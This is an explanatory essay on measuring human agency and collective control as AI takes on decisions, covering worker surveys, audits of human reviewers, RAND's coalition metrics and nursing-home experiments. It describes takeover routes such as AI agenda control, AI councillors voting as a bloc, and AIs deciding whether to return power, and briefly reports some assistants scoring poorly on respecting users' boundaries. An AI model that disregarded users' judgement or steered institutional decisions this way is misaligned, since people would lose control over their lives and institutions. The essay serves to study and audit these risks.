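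Scores can change quickly between versions. Claude 3.5 models scored 89–94% on social boundaries, while Claude 4 models scored 12–24%. Changes this large are a good reason to test every release. The newest models in the test date from mid-2025, so the scores are a poor guide to present assistants. The test messages are in English, and each conversation ends after one exchange, so the test could miss an assistant that respects a user's judgement on the first day but gradually takes it over during the following year.

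### How much of a task workers want to keep

Many people will meet AI through an employer who decides how they use it. Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, introduced the Human Agency Scale to describe how much a person is involved in a task:

- H1: the AI does the whole task alone.
- H2: the AI needs minimal human input to do its best.
- H3: the person and the AI are equal partners and do better together than either would alone.
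- H4: the AI needs human input to complete the task.
- H5: the AI cannot function without continuous human involvement.

Between January and May 2025, 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations rated tasks from their own jobs, and 52 AI experts rated the same 844 tasks. The two groups chose the same level of human involvement for 26.9% of tasks. For 47.5%, the workers chose a higher level than the experts thought necessary. For the remaining tasks, about a quarter, the experts saw more need for a human than the workers did. In 47 of the occupations, workers most often chose equal partnership. The experts mostly chose H1 for 16 occupations, including computer programmers, proofreaders and travel agents.

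Shao and colleagues interpret the workers' ratings as the level of agency workers want. But the survey asked how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively", which is a question about what works. A proofreader who answered H4 might want to keep her role, or she might think that AI misses errors, in which case she disagrees with the experts about the technology rather than about agency.

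Another question in the survey asked how much workers wanted an AI to do a task for them if it could do it completely. On average, workers were in favour for 46.1% of tasks, even after considering their enjoyment of the work and the risk of losing their jobs. The most common reason was to free up time for more valuable work. In arts, design and media the figure was only 17.1%, and some workers there welcomed help with organising their work but not with creating it. What workers wanted to hand over correlated only weakly (0.17) with what the experts thought AI could do.

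Workers' desire for automation also had little to do with what people were using AI for. The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for 1.26% of use in an earlier sample of Claude conversations. Some of them may be small, but the figure is another reason not to treat use as a sign of what people have chosen to delegate.

The Human Agency Scale measures involvement rather than agency, and Shao and colleagues say that higher levels are not inherently better. A shop owner who hands her accounts to an AI is at H1, but she has full control because she can check them or take them back whenever she likes. A clerk whose AI needs him to press a button every minute may control nothing, even though he is at H5. The experts' ratings will also tend to fall as AI improves, whether or not anyone's control changes. To measure agency at work, a survey would need to record the level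 a worker wants, the level she has, and whether she or her employer chose it.

### When a human has the last word

The researcher Antonio Aloisi was once put on an airline's waiting list because its algorithm had sold more tickets than there were seats. *De la pantomime du contrôle humain* (Guillaud, 2026) recounts that staff were there to help, but the two free seats went to the first two people on the list, whatever anyone's circumstances. The person who carried out the final step had no power to change it.

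Lawmakers have started to worry about this kind of oversight. In September 2026 the UK Parliament published the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), after an inquiry with ten hearings and over 70 written submissions. The committee had heard of AI systems that profile prisoners and flag workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. It called for a dedicated AI law, a new regulator and bans on the most dangerous uses. It also wrote in its summary, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop does not amount to meaningful involvement in automated decisions. The government had two months to reply and, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, made no commitments by the deadline.

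The committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to form their own view, not one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, adds that they need permission, practical power and enough time to act on that view. Crick, who advises a UK government department but was writing in a personal capacity, cites a 2022 review by Green of 41 policies that require human oversight. Green argued that many of them rely on people to do things that evidence suggests they can't do reliably, and that the policies may give false reassurance about flawed systems. The same doubt applies to any rule that requires a minimum level of human participation in public decisions.

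The obvious statistic is the override rate, or how often reviewers reject the AI's recommendations. Suppose two benefits offices each handle 10,000 applications a month, and reviewers in both override 2% of the recommendations. The figures below are invented and assume that every application has a right answer.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 200 | 2,000 |
| Wrong recommendations that reviewers override | 190 | 40 |
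| Correct recommendations that reviewers override | 10 | 160 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong decisions after review | 20 | 2,120 |

Office A has an excellent system and careful reviewers. Office B has a poor system, and its reviewers approve everything except one application in 50, which they reject without reading, perhaps because a manager wants evidence of human oversight. Office B's decisions would be slightly better without the reviewers.

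The override rate can't distinguish the offices because it depends on three unknown quantities. If $e$ is the share of recommendations that are wrong, $c$ the share of wrong ones that reviewers override and $f$ the share of correct ones that they override, the override rate is

$$o = ec + (1-e)f$$

In Office A, $e$ is 2%, $c$ is 95% and $f$ is about 0.1%. In Office B, $e$ is 20%, while $c$ and $f$ are both 2%. Many other combinations would give the same total.

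An auditor can measure $c$ directly by planting errors. She takes 100 applications with recommendations she knows are wrong and mixes them into the month's work, without telling the reviewers which ones they are. The reviewers in Office A should catch about 95 of them and those in Office B about two. Chance might change either result by a few cases, but not by nearly enough to make the two offices hard to tell apart. Airport security services use a similar method when they project images of weapons onto scans of ordinary luggage.

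If the auditor also plants applications with correct recommendations, she can estimate $f$ and then work out how often the system itself is wrong:

$$e = \frac{o-f}{c-f}$$

For Office A this gives 2%. For Office B it gives zero divided by zero, because the reviewers there reject good and bad recommendations at the same rate, so their rejections don't help distinguish the two.

The planted errors have to resemble the system's real ones, because reviewers might notice an applicant aged 200 and still miss an unfair assessment of somebody's disability. The auditor should plant too few errors to change how reviewers work, and she has to remove them before anyone loses a payment. She should also follow a planted case far enough to see whether the override takes effect. If reviewers catch 95% of the errors but a later stage of the software reverses 40% of their overrides, they prevent only 57%.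 Ostrey's council needs this second check because the councillors might notice every flaw in the budget and still be unable to correct any.

Some decisions have no right answer, such as whether to spend money on roads or a library. In these cases, an auditor can test reviewers' independence by having them decide a random sample of cases before they see the AI's recommendation. If they agree with the AI in 80% of those cases, but in 98% of similar cases where they see the recommendation first, then seeing it first has changed at least 18 decisions in every 100. Some of those changes may be for the better, since a good adviser ought to change people's minds. But the 98% is not evidence that the reviewers and the AI reached the same view separately.

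Time per decision is easier to collect and can sometimes rule out careful review. If three people share the 10,000 applications and each works 160 hours a month, they have just under three minutes for each one. If it takes ten minutes to read an application properly, they can read fewer than three in ten, and would be unlikely to catch 95% of the errors unless most were obvious at a glance. A long enough time is much weaker evidence that the review was careful, because a reviewer may leave a file open without reading it. Checking whether reviewers spend longer on difficult cases than on easy ones is more informative.

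All of these statistics cover only what happens after a recommendation reaches a person, and by then the AI may have made the main decision. Suppose software cuts 400 job applicants to a shortlist of five, and a manager picks one. She might have an override rate of 80%, rejecting the top-ranked applicant in most hiring rounds, and still never see the 395 people left off each shortlist. On the empowerment measure, choosing freely from all 400 applicants would give her 8.6 bits of control, while choosing from five gives her 2.3.

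Researchers should record who set the shortlist, whether the manager can search the rejected applications, and how often she appoints one of the rejected applicants. If she wrote the selection criteria and can change them, she has much more control than her final choice suggests. To test whether that control is real, researchers could add a few invented applicants who clearly meet her criteria and check whether any make the shortlist, or whether she finds them among the rejected.

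A reviewer with plenty of time, information and authority is still only one of the people involved. Crick points out that the applicant also has agency to lose and may not know that AI played a part. She needs to be told this, to be given reasons she can understand and to have an effective way to complain. Auditors could test the complaints process much as they test reviewers, by submitting appeals against decisions they know are wrong and counting how many succeed. In Office B, an applicant's best hope might be an appeal, but the office's override rate would not show whether appeals work.

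## Measuring collective control of institutions

A resident of Ostrey could choose her own meals, refuse a treatment and win an appeal against a benefits decision, but have no say in how much the town pays its households or whom its care service treats first. People can only make decisions like these together. A single voter has almost no influence even in a healthy democracy, so measuring collective control requires finding out which groups could get a different result if they wanted one.

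### Counting the groups that can decide

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, approach this through social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into decisions. Their report, from the US research organisation RAND, relies on the idea of a decisive coalition, which is a set of decision-makers who can settle an outcome if they agree. The coalition is minimal if it cannot lose a member and still settle the outcome. Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics:

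- the distribution of decisive coalitions, or which groups can settle outcomes
- the size of the minimal coalitions
- the composition of the minimal coalitions, such as how many of their members are human

Ostrey's council has five seats and decides by simple majority, so any three members can pass a motion. The minimal coalitions are therefore the ten groups of exactly three. If AI systems hold $a$ of the seats, $\binom{5-a}{3}$ of the minimal coalitions contain only humans and $\binom{a}{3}$ contain only AIs.

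| AI seats | All human | Mixed | All AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The first AI seat carries only a fifth of the votes, but it removes six of the ten all-human coalitions. Once AIs hold three seats, the human members can no longer pass anything on their own, and the AI members can. Every row has ten minimal coalitions of three members each, so only the composition metric reflects the change.

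Moon and Boudreaux call this way of losing control "AI enfranchisement." A second is human disenfranchisement, where fewer humans take part in decisions. If Ostrey cut its council from five people to three, two of them could pass a motion, so the size metric would fall from three to two. The third is agenda control, where AI shapes which options people can choose from.

An AI can join a coalition without holding an official seat. A councillor who always votes as her AI assistant suggests has in practice given it her seat, although the minutes would record a human vote. Having councillors decide before they see the AI's advice, as auditors can have reviewers do, would show how many seats humans actually control.

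The counts also don't account for members who vote together. Two AI councillors running on the same model probably would, and they would then need only one of the three humans to pass a motion. The humans would have to be unanimous to defeat them, even though the row for two AI seats looks fairly safe in the table. A standard measure of voting power is the probability that a member's vote changes the result if everyone else votes by tossing a coin. In a council of five independent members, each has a voting power of 37.5%. If two of them are AIs that always vote together, the pair has 75% and each human has 25%.

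### Who decides what the council votes on

Suppose all five councillors are human again and the town has a surplus it could spend on the library, the roads, a bus route, a swimming pool, a clinic or a tax rebate. Each councillor can rank all six options without ties. An AI picks two of the options, and the council votes between them.

There are still ten minimal coalitions, each made up of three people and no AI, so the three metrics are the same as before the AI arrived. But an option wins whenever the AI pairs it with something a majority likes less. An AI that can predict the votes can therefore bring about any of the six results except one that would lose to each of the other five, if there is one. Even if the library would beat everything else, the AI can leave it out and get the roads chosen by pairing them with a less popular swimming pool. The councillors still vote freely, and they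 might well be pleased to have avoided the pool.

In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle of the three routes, because people wouldn't know about the options the AI had excluded. Town councillors would presumably notice if an option for the library were missing, but they are less likely to notice the absence of one of 300 ways to restructure the town's debt.

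One way to measure agenda control is to count the minimal coalitions that can put a proposal to a vote, separately from those that can pass it. If any three members of a five-person council can force a vote, there are ten such coalitions, all human. If only the AI can put a proposal forward, the AI alone is the only one. A researcher could also show councillors the full list of options after each vote and record how often an excluded option would have beaten the winner.

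Evaluators also need to check what happens after the vote. If the software quietly reverses the council's amendments, no group of councillors is decisive over the budget, even if the town's constitution gives them that power. The council could test for this by passing a small amendment that it actually wants and tracking how the money is spent for a year.

People can also try to control an AI system's behaviour directly. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) treats deployed AI systems as social choice functions, which are rules that turn people's preferences into a collective decision. Researchers can then check the systems against the requirements that social choice theorists use to judge voting rules. One common requirement is that every outcome should be possible under some set of preferences. Ostrey's care service would fail it if the service treated patients in the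 same order no matter how many residents wanted to change it.

### Whether people could take control back

In the RAND model's formal end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. Moon and Boudreaux suggest monitoring how far an institution is from that state. This distance only makes sense alongside the composition metric, because a council of five people that requires unanimity also has a single minimal coalition, consisting of all five, even though AI hasn't taken it over.

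RAND worries about the version in which AIs are in control. Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might not be able to regain control: the AIs would have to decide to give power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complex. Coalition counts mainly address the first reason, so a council with five human members could still be unable to regain control because of the other two.

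*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes people's effective influence at a given time, which it describes on a conceptual scale from 0 to 1, from the probability that they permanently lose it. The town of Ostrey might score low on influence but be in little danger of losing it permanently if three retired accountants there could still draft a budget by hand. Twenty years later, its influence score might be the same and the danger much greater.

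Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making. Ostrey could test this by drafting a budget without the software every few years and recording how long it takes and what goes wrong. Moon and Boudreaux also suggest that policymakers consider a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions for areas such as democratic government, the military and critical infrastructure. A minimum of one human per coalition might do little to preserve human control, because Ostrey could still have two AI councillors who would need to win over only one person, possibly the councillor who always follows her assistant's advice.

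As of June 2026, RAND was still developing what Boudreaux calls agency audits. Developers already test new AI models for their potential to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The audits would assess how a new model might affect human decision-making in the institutions that use it. Boudreaux suggests watching three trends: how often people override the AI, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the AI handles. The override rate is a poor guide unless auditors also know how often the AI is wrong. The range of decisions seems more informative, especially if auditors record which ones people can reverse. The same model could advise one council and effectively replace another, so auditors would need to study the institutions as well as each new model.

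Official statements on AI increasingly mention human agency, but it is often unclear how to tell whether a policy has protected it. On 16 November 2026, the European Commission's science and ethics advisers published a joint statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. They want stronger testing and human oversight of AI uses that are high-risk, highly autonomous or hard to reverse, and a European capacity to evaluate AI independently of the companies that make it. The abstract lists human agency among the things that regulation should always safeguard, but offers no measure of it. The independent evaluators the advisers want could at least carry out agency audits once such audits exist.

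DG Humana's commentary *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026) asks whose agency the statement refers to. Its hypothetical example is a clerk who has forty minutes to check a ranked list of 200 housing applicants, or 12 seconds for each. She can move any name, but she can't see what the ranking left out, and the applicants can't tell her. Coalition counts for a council raise the same question because they measure the councillors' control over the budget but not the residents' control over the councillors.

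### Indicators for the economy, culture and the state

Nobody can list the decisive coalitions of a whole economy or culture because, unlike a council or board, it has no members or voting rules. Kulveit and colleagues, who set out the gradual disempowerment argument, suggest less direct indicators. The table lists these, along with a judgement on what data exist in 2026 and how each indicator could mislead.

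| Indicator | Data in 2026 | What it could get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| *Economy* | | |
| Labour's share of national income | Official statistics in most rich countries | Income from work can fall while people still control companies as owners |
| AI's share of national income | No official series, since national accounts do not separate AI from other capital | People may fully direct the AI that earns the money |
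| Share of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes | Apparently no public series | Companies may report who signed, rather than who decided |
| Spending by AI without supervision | Private payment records, with no apparent public total | A purchase within strict limits that a person set may count as unsupervised |
| Wealth in AI-heavy and human-centred industries | Researchers could combine company accounts with surveys of AI use | Share prices also reflect investors' hopes |
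| *Culture* | | |
| Human-made share of popular content | Partial figures from platforms and detection software | Much work is a mixture of the two |
| Number and depth of relationships with AI | Surveys of how many people use AI companions, with less on depth | Some of these relationships may increase people's agency |
| Changes in how culture spreads | Scattered studies, such as counts of words that chatbots overuse | A change in wording need not be a change in beliefs |
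| AI's ability to persuade, move people or create ideologies | Many experiments on persuasion, few on ideologies | A test shows what AI can do, rather than what it does |
| *State* | | |
| Complexity of legislation | Researchers can calculate it from published laws | A short, clear law can hand every decision to software |
| AI's role in law, policy and security | Partial lists of government uses, with much of security secret | A list gives minor and major uses the same weight |
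| Whether democratic mechanisms affect outcomes | Democracy indices, and studies comparing policy with public opinion | Institutions can look sound while software ignores them |

The best data tend to be on the indicators that measure agency least directly. Labour's share of income, for example, measures how much the economy depends on people rather than how much control they have over it. A chief executive's bonus raises it as much as a wage increase of the same total value for her cleaners. The share of corporate decisions made by AI is a much more direct measure. Auditors could estimate it from a sample of decisions on investment, prices and hiring, but most companies would probably refuse to take part unless the law required it.

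Measures of culture should track what people actually read, watch and listen to, as Kulveit and colleagues propose. In November 2025, AI-generated tracks made up about a third of new uploads to the music service Deezer, by its own estimate, but only about 0.5% of listening. Counting uploads would have suggested that machines were taking over music. Counting listening would still leave out recommendation software, which may influence musical taste more than the software that writes songs.

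The indicator on relationships could also record a gain in control as a loss. Angela, whom Jigsaw interviewed, felt far more in control of her life because of her chatbot, but she would raise the count of close relationships with AI.

Governments' use of AI is easier to list than to weigh. US federal agencies publish inventories of their AI uses, but these largely leave out defence and intelligence. The Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group that is highly critical of the Trump administration's AI policy, reports that agencies use AI to sort and categorise public comments on proposed rules. In an inventory, such a tool might take up one line, like a chatbot that answers questions about parking. Yet it could amount to agenda control if officials read only the summary and the software leaves out an objection that thousands of people made. An auditor could check by submitting comments with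 a distinctive argument and seeing whether it reaches the officials. (She would have to tell them afterwards, or she would be distorting the consultation herself.)

Among existing measures, democracy indices come closest to measuring collective control. *The Global State of Democracy Indices Methodology* (2026) describes one of the broadest sets, which covers 174 countries from 1975 to 2025. International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, builds these indices from 155 indicators, many of them experts' judgements. It scores representation, rights, the rule of law and participation separately and deliberately gives no overall score.

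International IDEA bases the scores on two principles, popular control over public decisions and political equality, and points out that neither guarantees the other. This matters because automation could make citizens perfectly equal by leaving none of them with any influence. A measure of agency should therefore give more weight to scores for control, such as whether parliament can oversee the executive. The scores for rights need more care because they cover people's resources as well as their liberties, and so partly measure welfare.

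A country run like Ostrey might do well on most of these scores for years. Its elections would be free, its parties could campaign, and its parliament would have the legal power to question ministers. Experts would lower the score for parliamentary oversight only if they noticed that ministers no longer controlled the software either. Year-to-year changes could also be hard to interpret, because a slow decline can stay within the margin of error for a long time. International IDEA publishes uncertainty estimates for almost all of its indices, so researchers can check whether a change is larger than the margin of error.

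### An index of who has power over AI

Most of these indicators compare humans with AI. *The AI Power Disparity Index* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes comparing groups of people and organisations with each other. The index would track how much power technology companies, governments, researchers, civil society and others have to shape AI and its effects. It would cover four dimensions of that power: roughly, what it rests on, how the group exercises it, which matters it extends to and how strong it is.

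Kim and colleagues start from the political scientist Robert Dahl's 1957 definition, under which A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. They also discuss two later additions: the power to keep a subject off the agenda, which Bachrach and Baratz described in 1962, and the power to shape what people want. An index that left out this last kind could record a fall in power just as that power became complete, because nobody has to overrule people who already want what they will get.

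The index proposed by Kim and colleagues has no scores yet. They follow a ten-step handbook for building indices, and their paper covers the first step, the theory. It includes example indicators, but choosing the data, filling gaps and setting weights would come later. Kim and colleagues recommend deciding on the final design by the Delphi method, in which experts answer several rounds of questions anonymously and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. Participants would include technology companies, which know the most about AI but also have an interest in how the index measures their power.

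Kim and colleagues cite a warning against reducing power to a single number, but they also argue that indices influence policy because they are easy to interpret. Publishing the index's four dimensions separately would avoid some of the problems of a single number, but it would also attract less media coverage.

A more basic limit for measuring agency is that a disparity can shrink because everyone loses control. A post on the forum LessWrong, *human empowerment in an ai society*, separates cases where a few actors gain power at everyone else's expense from cases where all actors are stuck in a situation nobody wanted, such as an arms race. If AI companies' executives came to rely on their own systems as heavily as Ostrey's councillors do, the gap between executives and citizens might narrow, and the index would appear to improve, even though both groups had lost control. The index would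 measure concentration well, but it needs a measure of total human influence beside it.

### Rich states that need little from their citizens

Some governments already live largely on rents, such as oil income, rather than taxes. Political scientists call them rentier states. According to Kulveit and colleagues, people who pay little tax engage less in politics, and a government with wealth to distribute can keep the loyalty of the elites and the military. They expect similar pressures if states come to rely on AI profits.

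The table compares the Human Development Index from UNDP's 2025 report with scores from *Freedom in the World 2025* by Freedom House, a US organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties out of 100. None of the three Gulf states taxes wages. The table includes Norway as an oil-rich country that does.

| Country | Human Development Index, 2023 | Freedom House score, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
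| United Arab Emirates | 0.940 | 18 |
| Saudi Arabia | 0.900 | 9 |
| Qatar | 0.886 | 25 |
| Norway | 0.970 | 99 |

The United Arab Emirates ranks slightly above the United States on UNDP's Human Development Index, which does not measure collective control. Its example shows that a country can combine very high welfare with very little collective control for decades.

It is harder to say that oil caused the difference. The Gulf monarchies were not democracies before they became rich, so they are poor evidence on whether a democracy would lose its institutions if it stopped needing taxes. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and remained one, perhaps partly because it kept taxing its citizens and saved much of the oil money in a public fund.

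Researchers disagree about whether reliance on oil and minerals makes countries less democratic. Haber and Menaldo, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), followed countries over long periods and found no general tendency for it to do so. Andersen and Ross, in *The Big Oil Change* (2014), replied that oil did hinder democracy after the 1970s, when many governments took control of the industry from foreign companies and began to keep more of the profits. If they are right, the effect depends on who receives the money. Profits from AI go first to companies, and for most governments many of those companies are foreign. A state that depends on taxing them may listen to them rather than become independent of everybody.

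The Gulf states also differ from an automated society in who does the work. Foreigners make up nearly nine in ten residents of the Emirates and Qatar and do most of the jobs that machines would do in Ostrey. The citizens whom the state supports are therefore a privileged minority, and rulers have reasons to look after them that might not apply to a whole population living on state payments.

The comparison with oil states probably understates the risk of automation in one respect. A government funded by oil doesn't need its citizens' taxes, but it still needs people to staff its ministries, police and army, and they can refuse orders or change sides. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take over much of this work as well. No existing country shows what happens to collective control when a state needs neither its citizens' money nor their labour.

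## Testing whether a measure tracks agency or only welfare

The Gulf states show that welfare and collective control can diverge, but not whether a particular questionnaire or index can distinguish them. UNDP, which uses reported control as a proxy for agency, notes that agency correlates positively with mental well-being. Having control may make people feel better, but a question about control might also be an indirect way of asking people how they feel, in which case UNDP's agency gaps would mostly be welfare gaps.

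### How far the answers overlap

The easiest test is to check how closely answers about control track answers about life satisfaction. *The Freedom to Be Happy*, an unsigned analysis of the World Values Survey and its European counterpart, pools 637,215 responses from 1981 to 2022. Average satisfaction was 4.8 out of 10 among people who reported the least control and 7.9 among those who reported the most. Within countries, and with health and income held fixed, one standard deviation more control was associated with 0.30 standard deviations more satisfaction. The equivalent figures were 0.20 for self-rated health and 0.13 for perceived income.

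The 0.30 understates the plain correlation, because it leaves out whatever control shares with health and income. If control had a correlation of 0.25 with each of them, its correlation with satisfaction would be

$$0.30 + 0.25 \times 0.20 + 0.25 \times 0.13 \approx 0.38$$

Squaring this correlation gives the two answers' shared variance, about 15%. The overlap looks small, but that is partly because single survey answers are noisy.

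In the same analysis, average control and average satisfaction correlate much more strongly across 107 countries, at 0.77. Averaging removes most individual differences and leaves differences between countries, such as wealth, safety and habits of answering surveys. The country-level correlation is therefore weak evidence about whether one person's answers on control and satisfaction measure the same thing. People in the Netherlands, Japan, Italy and Switzerland are more satisfied than their reported control would predict, and people in Tanzania, Zimbabwe and Moldova are less so. In a society that had automated away people's control but kept them comfortable, satisfaction should exceed the predicted level by more than it does in the Netherlands, provided that people there knew what they had lost.

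Aalto University's *Having autonomy in your life is more important in wealthier countries* describes a 2026 study by Frank Martela and colleagues, who used World Values Survey interviews with nearly 100,000 people in 66 countries. They found a link between control and well-being in every part of the world, and a stronger one in rich, individualistic countries. There were a few exceptions. According to Particle.news' *Global Study Finds Autonomy Tied to Happiness Worldwide*, control had no significant link with happiness in Nigeria or Lebanon, or with life satisfaction in Iraq. This is modest evidence that the questions measure different things, since two versions of one question should go together everywhere. (A bad translation could also weaken the link.)

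The stronger link in rich countries matters more here because those countries will probably automate first, but it is harder to interpret because it is consistent with two explanations. Martela suggests that people may mind a lack of control more once they have enough money, in which case satisfaction surveys would detect part of any loss of control. Alternatively, comfortable people may answer both questions from a general sense that life is going well.

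To judge any of these correlations, researchers need to correct for measurement error. A measure's reliability, in the sense needed here, is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between people. The rest is noise, such as a misheard question or a number picked in a hurry. Noise in either measure weakens the correlation between them, and a standard formula undoes this:

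$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{\text{reliability}_1 \times \text{reliability}_2}}$$

Suppose a survey finds a correlation of 0.45 between control and satisfaction, and the reliabilities of the two measures are 0.5 and 0.7. Corrected for measurement error, the correlation is $0.45/\sqrt{0.35}$, or about 0.76, so the overlap is large rather than moderate.

A corrected correlation of 0.76 is probably low enough for control and satisfaction to be separate. Psychologists usually start to doubt that two measures differ when the corrected correlation passes about 0.85 or 0.9. At 0.76, satisfaction accounts for 58% of the real variation in control. Among equally satisfied people, the standard deviation of control would still be about 65% of that in the whole population, since $\sqrt{1-0.76^2}$ is 0.65. Noise is the practical difficulty, because with a reliability of 0.5,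 about 63% of the variation in reported control among people who gave the same satisfaction score would be error. A survey meant to find contented people without control therefore needs several questions about control.

A low correlation with life satisfaction would not prove that a measure tracks agency. Shoe size, for example, has almost no correlation with life satisfaction, and it doesn't measure agency. Even a perfect measure of control will follow welfare closely where poverty and illness damage both, so a high correlation doesn't prove that the measure tracks only welfare. Researchers can use the overlap test to discard a measure that duplicates life satisfaction, but they need other tests before trusting one that doesn't.

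### Changing control while care stays the same

A stronger test is to give some people more control, keep their care or money as similar as possible, and see which measures change. In 1973 the psychologists Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin tried this in a Connecticut nursing home. They chose two floors with similar residents and randomly picked which one would get more control. The administrator told the 47 residents of the fourth floor that they were responsible for themselves, and mentioned decisions they could make, such as how to arrange their rooms. They could also choose a plant to look after and one of two nights to watch a film. The administrator told the 44 residents of the second floor that the staff were responsible for them. These residents were given plants that the nurses watered, and the staff decided which night each resident would see the film.

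Langer and Rodin reported in *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976) that residents on the fourth floor improved more in alertness, active participation and general well-being than those on the second. The World Database of Happiness entry *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)* gives average happiness scores from a week before the talks and three weeks after. They rose from 6.31 to 6.65 on the fourth floor and fell from 5.99 to 5.84 on the second. These averages cover only 45 people, fewer than half of the residents.

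Langer and Rodin also asked residents how much control they had, and the answers did not differ significantly between the floors. People who cite the experiment seldom mention this result, though it matters most for measurement. Over a fifth of residents said they didn't understand what the researchers meant by control. If the treatment did give residents more control, the change showed up in their reported happiness but not in their answers about control.

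The design had other weaknesses. Hall, in *Hotels and houseplants*, points out that one floor might have had kinder staff, more sunlight or fitter residents. Choosing similar floors reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because randomly assigning two floors amounts to a single coin toss. If one floor had better nurses, there was an even chance that their effect would be attributed to the responsibility treatment. Nurses from the same two floors also supplied many of the ratings, although they did not know about the treatments.

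Rodin and Langer went back 18 months later and reported that seven of the 47 residents on the fourth floor had died, compared with 13 of the 44 on the second. This result made the experiment famous, but it contained a statistical error, which the journal corrected a year later. The correction, which Hall quotes, gives the z-score (the size of the difference relative to what chance typically produces) as 1.73 rather than 3.14. A difference at least that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time, rather than 0.2%. Hall goes too far in concluding that there was no true effect on mortality, because a small sample can easily miss a real effect. But the 8% assumes that Langer and Rodin assigned residents one by one, when they assigned whole floors, so the true uncertainty is greater and the mortality result is too weak to rely on. Hall counts more than 900 citations of the original paper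 and possibly as few as three of the correction.

*Effects of a Control-Relevant Intervention on Nursing Home Residents' Perceived Competence*, a smaller nursing-home experiment, combined a similar message with actual opportunities to exercise control, which is a better test of agency than giving residents a talk and a plant. But with only 14 people in each group, researchers can reliably detect only effects of about one standard deviation or more, and few treatments have effects that large.

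An experiment that the psychologist Richard Schulz published in 1976 separates control from care much more neatly. He assigned 40 residents of a retirement home individually to four groups of ten, and students visited three of the groups for two months. Residents in the first group decided when the visits took place and how long they lasted. The second group got visits of the same number and length and knew in advance when to expect them, but had no say in the schedule. The third group got the same amount of company, but the students came without notice. The fourth group had no visits.

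Residents who scheduled the visits did better on measures of health, mood and activity than those who got surprise visits or none. But so did residents who only knew when the visitor was coming, and Schulz found no significant difference between them and the residents who chose. The benefit seems to have come from predictability rather than control. (With ten people per group, he could have missed a modest extra benefit from choosing.)

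This comparison is almost ideal for testing a measure of agency because the two groups received the same visits and had similar welfare, but only one group set the schedule. A good agency measure should give that group a higher score. A measure that scored both groups the same would be tracking predictability or welfare. This distinction would matter in Ostrey because an automated care service could make people's days extremely predictable without letting them decide anything.

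Schulz and Barbara Hanusa followed up with the residents in Schulz's experiment two, two and a half, and three and a half years after the visits ended. The groups that had benefited had declined sharply in health and zest for life, while the other two had stayed roughly stable. Very few people were left to compare, and the decline affected those who had only known the schedule as well as those who had set it. Still, the result suggests that a test lasting a few months can miss the harm of giving people something and then taking it away.

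The largest experiments are the Cash and Counseling trials, which began in Arkansas in 1998 and later ran in Florida and New Jersey. They covered more than 6,500 disabled people on Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people with low incomes. Half, chosen at random, could take a monthly allowance worth about as much as the agency care they would otherwise have had. They could use it to hire their own carers, including relatives, or to buy equipment, with help from counsellors and bookkeepers. The other half stayed with the usual agencies.

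This transferred real authority, which an outsider could verify by checking who hired and dismissed the carers. After nine months, adults with a budget were much more likely than the others to be very satisfied with their care and with how they were spending their lives. They also had fewer unmet needs, and their health was no worse. This evidence is far better than any from the nursing homes because thousands of individuals were randomly assigned.

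The trials did not test control alone, however. In Arkansas, Medicaid spent about twice as much on personal care for the budget group in the first year, largely because agencies often failed to deliver the hours the other group was entitled to. Some of the gain in satisfaction must have come from getting more care. Everyone in the trials had also volunteered, so the results may not apply to people who would rather leave the paperwork to an agency.

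More control often raised welfare in these experiments, which complicates using them to separate agency from welfare. This doesn't make agency a part of welfare, because a cause is distinct from its effect. Exercise makes many people happier, for example, but nobody measures how far they ran by asking how happy they are. If control raises welfare, researchers have a reason to measure control separately, since otherwise they can't tell whether a rise in welfare came from people's own decisions or from better service.

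A cleaner experiment would also change welfare without changing agency. Suppose Ostrey gave one random group of households better meals with no say in the menu, and let another group choose among the usual meals. Satisfaction might rise by half a point in both. If a measure of agency rose by 0.1 points in the group with better food and by 1.2 in the group that chose, it would be responding to the choice. If it rose by half a point in both groups, it would be measuring satisfaction instead of agency. Most published experiments have no group whose welfare improves without more control, so they can show that a measure responds to control but not that it is unaffected by welfare.

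### Comparing people whose control is already known

Experiments are often impractical for the most important decisions, because no town will let researchers randomly assign control of its budget to software. Researchers can instead compare groups whose level of control they already know from other evidence. The important group is people who are well cared for but directed by others, such as residents of an excellent care home where the staff decide everything. They should score high on welfare and low on agency.

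That group needs to be compared with several others. Comparing it with residents of an equally good home who run their own days shows whether a low score comes from a lack of control or just from living in an institution. Including people with poor care, both those who direct it and those who don't, shows how much the measure depends on the quality of care. The scores below are invented, on a scale from 0 to 10.

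| Group | Life satisfaction | Measure A | Measure B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good care, staff decide | 8 | 3 | 8 |
| Good care, residents decide | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Poor care, staff decide | 4 | 2 | 4 |
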